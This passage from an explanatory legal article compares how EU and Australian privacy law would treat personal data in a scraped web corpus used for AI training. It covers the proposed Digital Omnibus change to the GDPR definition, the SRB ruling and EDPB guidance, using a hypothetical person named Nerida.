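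### The proposed change to the EU definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. As Millendorf explains, it would have added three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data, writing into law the idea that information can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported simpler rules but opposed this change, according to GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*.

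Member state governments, acting through the Council of the EU, soon dropped the new definition. IAPP reported that it was missing from a leaked draft of February 2026, and a compromise text in May also omitted it. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council's position, agreed on 21 October, keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

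The SRB ruling still applies even though the new wording was dropped, because it interprets the existing definition of personal data. Coded data is therefore not personal for everyone merely because somebody has the key, as the older view held. Lawyers writing on Mondaq expect the ruling to help AI developers who receive large coded datasets from other organisations.

Other parts of the Council's position may matter more to developers than the definition of personal data. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that member states want to open up personal data for AI training. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), called this "digital expropriation". If the Parliament agrees, developers could train on more data that is still personal, so the definition will matter less.

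### One web corpus under both laws

Suppose a developer with offices in Sydney and Dublin copies a large part of the web, removes 99 per cent of the names, email addresses and phone numbers, and keeps the result on its own secure servers. Australian and EU privacy law both apply to the copying, since the original pages are full of names. After the removal, some of the remaining text could count as personal under one law but not the other. No court or regulator has ruled on such a corpus, so the answers here are predictions.

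| What remains in the corpus | Australian test | EU test |
|---|---|---|
| The news story about Nerida's hip, without her name, while the original is online | Personal | Personal |
| Posts by saltbush71 from a forum that has since closed | Possibly de-identified while access is restricted | Probably personal if the developer could identify her |
| Names the software missed | Personal, though a regulator might treat a few as minor errors | Personal, and the whole corpus counts as containing personal data |
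| A listing with the sale price of 8 Mill Lane | Possibly about the house and not about Nerida | Personal if someone uses it to assess her |

Both laws count the news story as personal data because anyone with the text can find Nerida's name with one search. They also give extra protection to health information.

It is less clear whether the forum posts count as personal. In Australia, the developer could make I-MED's argument by pointing to its locked servers, staff contracts and the effort needed to identify each writer. That argument is weaker now that an AI agent can attempt an identification for a few dollars. It would be weaker still in the EU. The EDPB warns against assuming that a lack of motive will stop people from trying, and it includes rogue employees among the people a developer may have to consider.

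When some names are missed, the EDPB and the OAIC differ mainly on how much of the corpus the law covers. The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every person in it. Otherwise the GDPR covers the whole dataset, unless the developer handles the personal and anonymous parts separately. In the I-MED case, the OAIC accepted that a few mistakes did not change its view of the rest of the data. But a web corpus that still had 1 per cent of its names could contain millions, far more than the "very small number" of errors that Annalise.ai reported.

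The property listing shows why the proposed Australian change from "about" to "relates to" could matter. Under EU law, information about an object can relate to its owner if someone uses it to evaluate or treat that person in a particular way. The EDPB gives the example of an official using a house's value to work out the owner's taxes. A lender might similarly use the price of 8 Mill Lane to judge Nerida's finances.

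Training on a corpus can be lawful in the EU even if the corpus counts as personal data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, accept that a company may have a legitimate interest in training a model. The company must show that it needs the data and that people's rights don't outweigh its interest. Replacing names with placeholders can help it meet this test, as can removing duplicates and leaving out websites that prohibit scraping. Scrubbing could therefore make the training lawful even if it doesn't make the corpus anonymous.

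Nerida's hip operation is a harder case, because the GDPR generally prohibits using health data without a special exemption. The EDPB suggests that developers might be able to rely on a 2019 ruling about search engines, which limited the ban to what an operator could reasonably control. A developer could do so only if it had collected the health data by accident, tried to filter it out, and deleted any it found later. It would also have to test the model for leaks and block such details in its output. An Australian developer that had de-identified the story well enough would have none of these duties under the Privacy Act.

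The two laws would differ less if the developer published the corpus. In Australia, the developer could no longer rely on secure servers or staff contracts. In the EU, it would have to consider everyone likely to receive the files, including investigative journalists and Nerida's neighbours.
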